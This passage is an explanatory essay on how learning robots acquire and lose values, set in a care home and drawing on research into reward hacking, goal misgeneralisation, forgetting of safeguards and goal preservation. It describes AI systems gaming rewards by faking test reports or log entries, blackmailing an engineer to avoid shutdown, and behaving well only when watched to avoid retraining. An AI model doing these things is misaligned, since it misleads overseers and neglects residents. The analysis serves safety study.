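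Staff who watch the robot face a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Observers can't predict from its record which one it would choose for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure, because two internal models fit the record equally well but would lead it to opposite choices. Bellot and colleagues prove that in other cases past behaviour does rule out some choices.

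Armstrong and Mindermann identify a deeper problem. Imagine that the robot somehow knew what the carer would do in every possible situation, and that she would walk straight in on the silent resident. She might not care about that resident's privacy, or she might care and be too tired to act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The robot can observe only $\pi$. Now define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

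$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A carer who wants to protect privacy and does it well behaves exactly like a carer who wants to violate privacy but always fails. Nobody would believe the second description, but no observation counts against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the robot can't choose between the two descriptions by preferring the simpler one, as scientists usually do with rival explanations, because the two are about equally simple. A third description, in which the carer wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, is probably simpler than the true one, which would have to include her tiredness, forgetfulness and biases. The robot therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, and it can't get these from observation alone.

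People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Designers could try to build them in. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training on behaviour in tasks where the researchers already know the reward. For instance, carers might fetch listed items as quickly as they can at the end of a long shift, so the robot learns what mistakes tired people make. This should work better for fetching than for privacy, because it is much harder to say in advance how much privacy should count.

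### From what people do to what they should do

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem. The philosopher David Hume argued that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. A robot that learns from people faces a gap between what they do and what they want, and another between what they want and what is right. Suppose the night staff wake every resident at six so that they can finish before their shift ends at seven. The robot may correctly infer that the staff want to leave on time, but it doesn't follow that it should wake anybody.

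One reply is that designers can supply the missing premise, for example that residents should decide when they get up, and leave the robot to learn each resident's preferences by observation. In a home with forty residents, the robot will learn far more than anyone could have programmed. But the premise is still top-down design, and everything the robot learns about getting up depends on it.

Another reply is that people also criticise what they do. Some residents complain about the early start, and a new nurse may ask why it's necessary. A robot that learns from complaints as well as routines has some evidence that the routine is wrong. But it would need to give that evidence enough weight. If it only counted examples, the nurse's one question would be outweighed by the forty times the routine is carried out every morning.

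## Why can rewarding good conduct produce bad conduct?

A manager who doesn't want residents woken at six could reward the robot for every resident still asleep at seven. The robot might learn to open doors quietly. It might also learn to ignore the call bell of a man who has been awake since five, because answering it disturbs his neighbours. Both habits raise the score, and learning, like artificial evolution, favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the manager intended it.

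Groups of evolving robots are well suited to studying this, because researchers can rerun evolution many times and change one condition at a time.

### Keeping quiet about food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated robots looking for food in an arena that also contained poison. The food and the poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also flash a blue light, which the others could see with their cameras. Flashing the light did not itself change a robot's score.

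Each generation had 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. The program took the 20% with the highest individual scores, mixed and mutated the 33 genes that set up their neural networks, and randomly assigned the offspring to new groups. It did this for 500 generations, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times.

In one experiment, researchers made ten robots flash blue light at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, blue light collected around the food and gave its position away, and the robots evolved to drive towards the light. This was bad for robots already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed each other off.

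In the next experiment, the flashing could evolve too. At first the robots still flashed at random, and for 16 generations their light revealed more and more about where the food was. Then they began to flash less, especially near the food, and from generation 52 on they were much less likely to flash near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near food.

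The robots never completely stopped revealing where the food was. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so flashing while feeding did a robot less harm and selection against flashing weakened. About 11% of the final robots still flashed more than half the time when they were near food.

Mitri and colleagues rewarded robots for finding food, and the robots they got also concealed it. Food was scarce and each robot was scored alone, so robots that attracted a crowd to their own food scored lower and left fewer copies. Nothing in the experiment requires a robot to intend anything, so this need not be deception. It seems more important that the rewarded behavior was harmless.

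A care home with several robots could accidentally set up the same conditions if it counted the meals each robot delivered and regularly copied the policy of whichever delivered the most to the rest. A robot that signaled where the loaded trolley was would lose deliveries to the others. After enough rounds of copying, the robots might all stop signaling, and lunch would be slower for everyone.

### When robots share

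Competition doesn't always win. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when evolution should favour altruism, meaning behaviour that costs the helper something and benefits someone else. If the individuals who receive help tend to carry the same genes as the helper, genes for helping can spread even though each helper loses by it. Hamilton's rule states the condition:

$$rb - c > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad r > \frac{c}{b}$$

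Here $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipients, and $r$ is the helper's genetic relatedness to them, which is 1 for clones and 0 for individuals no more alike than any two members of the population.

Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of altruism in animals, but they can set them in a simulation. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether it kept the points for an item or gave points to be shared equally among the other seven. The researchers set relatedness, $r$, by varying the proportion of clones in each group. They tested five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each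 of the 25 combinations.

Suppose keeping an item earns a robot 1 point, while sharing it earns the others 4 points between them. Then $c/b = 0.25$. In a group of clones, $rb - c = 1 \times 4 - 1 = 3$, so sharing should spread. In a group of unrelated robots, $rb - c = 0 \times 4 - 1 = -1$, so sharing should die out, even though everyone would be better off if they all shared.

The rule predicted the outcome every time. Sharing became common when $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots still shared about half their items, as they had at the start, and populations differed widely because only chance was changing them. Even when the cost of sharing was a hundredth of the benefit, unrelated robots shared almost nothing, while related robots shared a great deal.

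*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar result for robots in pairs. Robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance if they couldn't see the partner, so they were actively avoiding giving help.

All the robots in the sharing experiment had the same body, the same kind of network and the same task. Whether they became generous depended on which robots they were grouped with and how much they gave up by sharing. This counts against the hope that robots will become cooperative simply by living in groups, but it also gives designers two conditions they can adjust. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reviews an earlier experiment in which robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which rewarded only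 the robot that pushed. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* explains that large tokens rewarded every member of the group, and when the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together.

If the care home scored its robots as a team, they would probably start signalling where the trolley is. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the general point that the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare, the better the group does at its user's task. But the residents are not part of that group, so their comfort affects which policies are kept only if the score includes it. If it doesn't, robots that cooperate perfectly could still hurry forty people through lunch.

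### Paid for quiet

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained on a task called Assemble-Nut. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, assigned rewards based on the camera record and the instruction. It often gave the reward before the robot had finished. As training went on, the robot collected more and more reward but never learned to complete the task. By contrast, the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer also opened the right one more often.

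Suppose the care home wants residents to be calm, and rewards its robot with one point for every minute in which a resident's room is quiet. A resident calls out. If the robot visits her, they talk for ten minutes and it loses ten points. If it stays away, she gives up calling after about two minutes and it loses only two. The robot learns to stay away. After some weeks she hardly calls at all, so the robot loses almost no points by leaving her unattended, and the manager's chart shows the home getting calmer every week.

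The microphone in this example works perfectly, but quiet was never the same thing as calm. The light-seeking agent's signal, by contrast, lost its meaning through semantic drift. The manager could add a penalty for calls that nobody answers, but each correction of this kind prevents only the trick that somebody noticed. The robot might then respond to a call by looking in briefly and leaving.

A more general defence is to have the learner check what an experience would teach it before learning from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a method in which the learner forecasts the policy it would have if it learned from an experience and the policy it would have otherwise, then scores both by its current standards. Experiences that lead to reward hacking tend to produce lower-scoring policies, so the learner can skip them. Without access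 to the true reward, the method did about as well in every task as a learner trained on it.

In one of the tasks, the learner is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The method prevented this only when the learner's model of the world tracked the actual tomatoes. The care-home robot would need a similar way of knowing how a resident is when she is silent, and if it had one, the manager could have based the reward on that in the first place. The method also requires the learner to have acquired decent standards before it has a chance to cheat.

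### The right reward and the wrong goal

Suppose that instead of using microphones, the manager has a nurse visit every resident at the end of each shift and score the robot on whether each of them got the help they needed. Even if the nurse never makes a mistake, the robot could still learn the wrong thing.

A care robot may be rewarded for helping residents in a home where, during its training, the ones who call out are exactly the ones who need help. It then earns the same reward whether it learns to help whoever needs it or to go where the noise is. Suppose it learns to go where the noise is, and a woman moves in who has lost her speech after a stroke. The robot copes well with whatever it finds in the noisy rooms, but it passes her door all night.

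In goal misgeneralisation, a learner competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, after training in which the right and wrong goals coincided. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts that Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers should distinguish this from a learner's inability to achieve its goal in a new situation. Their best-known example is a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the far right, often straight past the coin.

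The distinction matters in a care home because a robot that pursues the wrong goal does not look broken, whereas staff would call an engineer if it bumped into walls in an unfamiliar corridor. The distinction also affects the repair. Specification gaming calls for a better reward, but the nurse's scores were already correct, so the home has to change the situations the robot trains in.

Adding a few silent residents may not be enough, for a reason that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sets out mathematically. Suppose that one shift in a thousand includes somebody who needs help and can't call for it. A shift on which everyone gets help scores 10, and a shift on which that person is left alone scores 0. The two policies then compare as follows:

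| Policy | Average score | Largest shortfall on any shift |
|---|---|---|
| Help whoever needs it | 10 | 0 |
| Go where the noise is | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 | 10 |

Ordinary training is meant to maximise the average score, but it rarely reaches the maximum exactly. If it stops within a hundredth of a point of the maximum, it can produce the policy that ignores silent people. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score in a situation and the best policy's score there. The policy that ignores silent people is as bad as possible on that measure.

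The paper proves that a policy can misgeneralise when training approximately maximises the average, but not when training approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In simple simulated grids, the usual practice of randomly varying the training situations produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing methods based on regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the intended policy. These methods still depend on someone thinking to make silent residents possible in the simulator, because situations the simulator can't produce contribute no regret.

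### Familiar movements, wrong task

Today's robot models show a failure that closely fits this definition, although it was studied under another name. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T-N1.7 from Nvidia. The models performed fairly well when the researchers reworded the instructions for the same tasks or changed how objects looked. But when a change called for a different action, such as swapping the positions of two objects or naming a new target, success rates fell by at least 42 percentage points compared with the tasks the models had trained on.

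The robots rarely failed through clumsiness. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, π0.5 might cleanly pick up a bowl and put that there instead, because it had seen demonstrations with the bowl. In 69% of 381 trials designed to reveal what the model would do, it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task, sometimes another task from training, and occasionally a mixture. It did what the new situation required, or nearly did, in another 27%, and behaved incoherently in only 4%. GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of trials.

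The robot still responded to instructions and adjusted its movements to what it saw, even when it was doing the wrong task. When the researchers moved an object ten centimetres, π0.5 followed it. But when they swapped two objects and then moved them, it followed whichever object had taken the original one's place, in all nine trials. Changing the instruction often changed which familiar task it carried out.

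Chen and colleagues trace this to the training demonstrations, which paired each instruction with almost the same movement every time. A robot could fit the data either by finding the plate in the scene or by linking the instruction to a movement, just as a robot could attribute 500 knocks to respect for privacy or to fear of complaints. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't solve the problem.

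Performance did improve when the robot was shown scenes in which the same instruction required a different action, and was trained on the matching scenes together. With a fixed number of demonstrations, a physical robot arm's success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 out of 40 attempts to 35 out of 40. This suggests that goal misgeneralisation is sometimes quite fixable once somebody knows which two goals the robot is confusing.

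In an early version of the fix, the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the robot couldn't tell which of the two movements a scene called for. The care home could have the same problem. If a woman who is silent because she is asleep looks just like one who is ill, extra training cases will only confuse the robot until it gets a sensor that can tell them apart.

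Other work on these models also finds failures of ability. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that received camera images but no instructions. It fitted its training data reasonably well because it could infer the task from the scenery, but it succeeded almost 0% of the time in new surroundings. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested robot models on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar situations they often aimed at the right thing but moved badly. So not every failure in a new kitchen comes from a wrong goal.

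Staff who notice a robot pursuing the wrong goal may also find it hard to interrupt the robot. *RoboThink* (2026) reports that a corrected instruction is not enough once a robot has started on the wrong task, because the policy can follow the new instruction only from familiar states. For example, saying "No, the plate" might work before the robot reaches for the bowl but fail once it has lifted the bowl.

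### Does cheating spread?

So far, each failure has stayed within the task that produced it. But a robot that learns to game one reward might also behave worse in general, which would be more worrying.

The evidence comes from language models. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave the models programming problems and rewarded programs that passed a set of checks, but left three ways to cheat. A model could create an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program before the checks ran, or alter the report to show a pass.

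In one version the researchers described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In another version the models only read about the cheats in documents beforehand, and two of the four learned to use them.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the most extreme run of the second version, a model framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that gave it the chance, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in the other three tests. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misconduct. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model behaved significantly better after training than before.

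Other researchers have found that cheating spreads even less to other behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat and sometimes discovered new cheats in unfamiliar environments, but otherwise changed very little. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that the spread depends heavily on the model. After training on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models cheated on other coding problems far more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Together, these results indicate that gaming a reward can lead to wider misconduct, but that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

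The implications for robots are less clear, because all of these experiments used text. Vision-language-action models start from networks that learned from text and images, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how imperfect rewards lead models that handle images to take shortcuts. But people write about the cheats in the coding experiments as cheating. A model that has read a lot about programmers faking test results may connect this with other kinds of dishonesty, whereas it has probably read nothing that connects moving a gripper towards the wrong drawer with framing a colleague. Training on robot movements can also weaken the original model's reasoning abilities, according to *From Intention to Execution*, and it may weaken whatever would make misconduct spread from one area to another.

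The risk looks greater when a language model plans the robot's actions and keeps its records. If the care home rewards the robot for every completed entry in the night log, the model could learn to write "resident checked, asleep" without sending the robot to check. This is very similar to altering a test report, and the habit might spread, leading the robot to mislead a nurse about a fall.

### Does good conduct spread?

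If bad habits can carry over to new situations, good ones might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to train Anthropic's Claude models so that good habits would carry over. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed only good behaviour, so the larger improvement came from including the reasons.

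The next set of training examples looked quite unlike the test. In them, a person facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer without having to act itself. This worked as well as the best of the earlier training with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of this material was about the dilemmas in the test. The benefits also survived later reinforcement learning.

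Two further studies found that training can affect behavior beyond its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good conduct, but the models adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on larger models.

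OpenAI researchers got a more discouraging result when they trained a model on documents that portray AI as either well or badly behaved (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of a research team at Anthropic that training in good conduct often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

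Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, though both came from the same company within seven months of each other. Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Their successes show that good conduct can carry over, and Lindsey's statement suggests that it usually doesn't without unusual care. The conflict with OpenAI's result is harder to explain, since both companies used documents about how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to game rewards in training that encourages it.

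That last limitation matters a great deal for robots, which increasingly learn by practising for reward. The rest of their training mostly resembles the method that worked worst, because demonstrations show a robot what to do but not why. A company could add text explaining why someone should check on a resident who makes no noise. But Claude only had to apply what it learned from giving advice to choosing actions it could write down, while a robot would have to apply it to controlling its own movements. It might explain well to a nurse why silent residents need checking and still drive past the woman who can't call out, because the residents in quiet rooms were fine in all its demonstrations.

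## Do acquired values last while the robot keeps learning?

Suppose the care home's engineers solve that problem, and the robot starts looking in on the silent woman every night. A year later it may have stopped, because it keeps learning on the job. Training for a new task can overwrite what it learned about her. The people who give it feedback can leave, and its surroundings can change. The robot's own conduct also determines what experience it gets, and so what it learns next.

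### How learning one job can undo another

A neural network uses the same numerical weights for many tasks. In a tiny network invented for illustration, two weights set a robot's speed. Weight $a$ applies to every task, and weight $b$ applies only when the robot is walking with a resident, so its speed with a resident is $a + b$. After its first training, $a = 1.0$ and $b = -0.6$, which gives a gentle 0.4 metres per second. Engineers then train the robot to deliver meals faster, which raises $a$ to 1.4. The robot now walks with residents at 0.8 metres per second, twice as fast as before. Meal deliveries don't use $b$, so the new training didn't lower it to compensate.

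Catastrophic forgetting happens when new learning destroys much of what a network could do before. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured it on physical robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They trained the model π0.5 on five tasks in turn, with 500 demonstrations of each, and scored it from 0 to 100, with credit for partly finished attempts. In a second version, they used replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training.

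| Task, in training order | Trained on this task alone | After all five tasks | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Simulated robots have sometimes done much better without replay. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large models on one task after another by trial and reward, and found that success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points. To explain this, they use an approximation for the harm that new training does to old tasks:

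$$\text{added error on old tasks} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far the new training moves weight $i$, and $F_i$ measures how much the old tasks depend on that weight. A model with seven billion weights has plenty of room to learn without moving the ones the old tasks depend on. The researchers also restricted training to a small, structured adjustment of the weights. Learning from reward helped too, because it strengthens actions the robot already sometimes takes, while copying demonstrations can push it towards actions it would rarely try.

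All three features were necessary. When Hu and colleagues had the robot copy demonstrations instead of learning from reward, its final average success rate on one set of tasks was 29.9% rather than 81.2%. The physical arms learned by copying, with every weight free to change, which probably explains much of their forgetting.

A robot may partly retain a skill it seems to have lost. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in simulations, a large model regained its best performance on a forgotten task with roughly a tenth of the original training or less. Engineers could use this to restore good conduct with little retraining, but a bad habit they trained out might come back just as easily.

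### Losing a safeguard

These experiments measured skill, but a robot could keep all its skills and still lose a safeguard, such as waiting until a resident has a firm hold on a cup before letting go.

Most evidence about safeguards comes from language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that further training can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless, and that research on forgetting has focused on protecting skills. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this weakening as forgetting, in which new training changes weights that the refusals depend on.

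*HazardArena* (2026) tested a related problem on a physical robot arm. After training only on safe versions of five tasks, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe versions and 39.6% of matching hazardous ones, such as throwing away valuables and mixing cleaning products. When the researchers added examples of refusal, hazardous completions fell to 0.4%, and performance on the safe versions barely changed. This suggests that whenever engineers teach a robot a new skill, they also need to teach it when not to use it. The arm may never have had a safeguard, so the comparison doesn't show that it forgot one.

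### New rooms and new staff

A change of task can also disrupt a safeguard. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) put a coffee mug beside a simulated robot arm and penalised the arm for tipping it. One learning method designed to respect safety limits kept violations fairly low while the arm was learning to work a tap. Violations rose sharply when the task changed to pressing a button, although the rule about the mug was the same, and rose sharply again when the button task returned.

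In a care home, the feedback can change as well. Suppose the nurse who praised the robot for checking on the silent woman retires, and her replacement praises it for finishing its round by eleven. The check takes five minutes, so the robot learns to skip it. The learning method has worked as designed, but the feedback has become worse.

The same process can improve the robot's conduct. A resident recovering from a hip operation may stop wanting an arm to lean on, and the robot should learn to stop offering it. *Learning While Deploying* argues for continued learning partly because robots in use encounter new preferences and rare failures that no fixed set of training data covers. But a method that learns from feedback will respond to the impatient nurse and the recovering resident in the same way.

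### Learning from its own conduct

A robot that learns from its own work can change its own training data, even if the staff and residents stay the same. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots trained on their own recent successes, and older successes dropped out of the stored data. The researchers chose the tasks and people judged the results, which limited how far the robots could drift. A care-home robot that chose whom to visit would have more opportunity to drift.

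As an illustration, suppose the robot offers drinks to talkative and quiet residents, and at first divides its visits equally. It succeeds on 95% of visits to talkative residents and 80% of visits to quiet ones. Each week it copies its successful visits, so each group's share of next week's visits equals its share of this week's successes. The ratio of talkative to quiet visits after $n$ weeks is then

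$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^n$$

After ten weeks, about 85% of visits go to talkative residents, and after twenty weeks about 97% do. This happens because the robot collects less and less experience with quiet residents, even though every success label is correct and quiet residents never become harder to serve.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found more abrupt changes in language-model agents, which act through software and have no bodies. They simulated a customer-service agent that kept a record of past cases and ratings, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until the test at round 60, when it became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

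In another experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary software work. When it was given those notes, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the notes caused the drop. Models whose weights did change, through training on problems they had set themselves, gradually became less safe over 200 training steps.

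These results don't show how often a robot would change this way. But if a language model planned the care-home robot's day and kept notes on what had pleased people, one grateful remark about a skipped check might be enough to start a habit of skipping them.

### A thousand small risks

Even a small risk per update can add up. As an illustration, suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the safeguard that makes the robot check on the silent woman, and that the updates are independent. The chance of at least one break in 1,000 updates is

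$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

With one update a night, the robot would reach 1,000 updates in less than three years.

Real updates are unlikely to be independent, because each starts from the weights left by earlier ones. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) warns that repeated rounds of training could compound an agent's drift in unpredictable ways. If each update weakens the safeguard slightly, so that the risk of a break per update rises steadily from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 over 1,000 updates, the chance of at least one break is about 86%.

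Dependence can also lower the figure. Suppose one home in ten gives feedback that endangers the safeguard, with a 1 in 100 chance of a break at each update, and the other homes have no risk. The average risk per update is still 1 in 1,000, but only about 10% of homes will ever have a break. That advantage disappears if all the homes share one policy, because a bad update then reaches every robot. The 63% figure is therefore a good reason not to approve years of updates on the basis of one successful test, though it isn't a forecast.

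### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy before the robot starts work, which prevents forgetting but also prevents improvement. The phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would have stayed at 79.2% success instead of reaching 98.3%, and a robot that drives past the silent woman on its first night would do so every night. Engineers would also have to freeze the robot's memory, since Shao and colleagues' coding agent changed only through its notes. But a robot with a frozen memory couldn't learn that a new resident is allergic to milk.

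Replay lets the robot keep learning. Zhu and colleagues stored about 100 old demonstrations and used them for one training batch in five. Even about ten were enough to prevent forgetting on average. When they used the stored demonstrations for only one batch in twenty, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points, and when they used them for half the batches, the robot learned new tasks less well. Storage can also be a problem, as replay ran out of memory in two of Coursey and colleagues' three simulated settings. A care home would have to store recordings of residents, some of whom might object. It would also have to choose the recordings carefully, because recordings of pouring tea won't preserve the nightly check, and any bad conduct in the recordings will be preserved too.

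Engineers can instead add a training penalty for changing the weights that earlier tasks depend on most. The penalty has the same form as the approximation for forgetting. In one of Hu and colleagues' sets of simulated tasks, it reduced average success from 81.2% to 66.1% because it left the robot less free to learn. It may not prevent much forgetting either. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, one robot model that copied demonstrations lost an average of 70 percentage points on earlier tasks without protection, 61 with the penalty and about zero with replay.

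Coursey and colleagues combined weight protection with a reward that penalized safety violations. The arm no longer had a burst of violations when the task changed, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for the method that kept forgetting about the mug. Weight protection alone probably didn't cause the low success rate, since an arm with protection and no safety penalty succeeded 88% of the time. It seems more likely that the penalty made the arm too cautious to finish its work and the protection preserved that caution.

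Updating the robot in supervised batches lets people test each new policy before the robot uses it. If their tests catch nine in ten breaks, the risk in the illustration falls to 1 in 10,000 per update, or about 9.5% over 1,000 independent updates. However, testing takes staff time, and *Learning While Deploying* argues that collecting, training and redeploying in separate stages makes robots slow to adapt. A robot that frightens a resident on Monday may keep frightening her until Friday's update. Larger batches need fewer rounds of testing, but each update changes more at once. The staff will find out that the robot has stopped checking on the silent woman only if somebody thought to test for it.

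Attempts to repair the damage in language models have had limited success. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, but its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying a pattern linked to refusal from the original model's weights into the retrained model. This could at best restore safeguards that the original model had.

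### Would a capable robot protect its own values?

Some theorists expect a sufficiently capable agent to keep its values stable without any of these remedies. The argument comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put it into mathematical form. In outline:

1. An agent chooses whatever best serves its present goals.
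2. Those goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them.
3. So an agent that understands this and can influence its own future will normally avoid changes to its goals.

Suppose the robot values residents' comfort and expects to score 10 on comfort if it stays as it is. After an update that made it value speed instead, it would score 4 on comfort and 20 on speed. By its current standard, the update would lower its score from 10 to 4, so it has a reason to refuse. If it judged each future by the standard it would hold then, the update would raise its score from 10 to 20, and it would accept. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current standard. "Harmless" here means only that the agent won't swap its goals for easier ones, not that those goals are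 good.

Most learning robots don't meet these conditions. A policy that controls the next few seconds of an arm's movement doesn't forecast its next round of training or decide what goes into it. The simulated light-seeker that drifted into avoiding light had no separate standard for detecting the change. The customer-service agent influenced its own future by producing the cases that went into its memory, but it didn't predict how granting a refund would affect its later choices. Engineers can build in foresight and control, as they did for the tomato-watering learner that forecast the effect of each experience before learning from it.

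Even a capable agent might let some of its values change. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that builds petrol and electric cars. The agent has an incentive to avoid creating successors with different rewards only if the difference would change what they do. Similarly, a robot that expected never to meet another silent resident would have no reason to stop its concern for such people from fading. An agent might also give up its goal deliberately. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It accepts a new goal because obeying the order to change will lead to more paperclips than refusing.

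*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a more basic objection: an agent does nothing irrational by abandoning a goal, because it then no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about rationality, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what agents will do. When the agent decides whether to abandon its goal, it still has that goal, and if it chooses by forecasting how well the goal will be served, it will usually keep the goal.

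The argument applies equally to bad goals. If a robot has learned to value quiet rooms, retraining it to answer the call bell will lead to more noise, so by its present standard it has a reason to avoid the retraining. A robot built to preserve itself has a reason to avoid the off switch in the same way. If the robot that values quiet were capable enough, it might answer the bell whenever the manager was on the ward, so that nobody saw a need to retrain it.

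Stability is therefore worth having only if the robot's values are correct or the robot stays open to correction. If it has learned to ignore people who can't call out, a method that prevents forgetting will prolong their neglect. The home can't be sure in advance that it has taught the robot the right values, so the robot's willingness to let people inspect, stop and retrain it most needs to last. But further training can weaken that willingness, like any other learned safeguard. Openness to correction also makes the robot's conduct depend on who corrects it, and in this home that could be the nurse who wants the round finished by eleven.

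## Can written rules keep acquired conduct within bounds?

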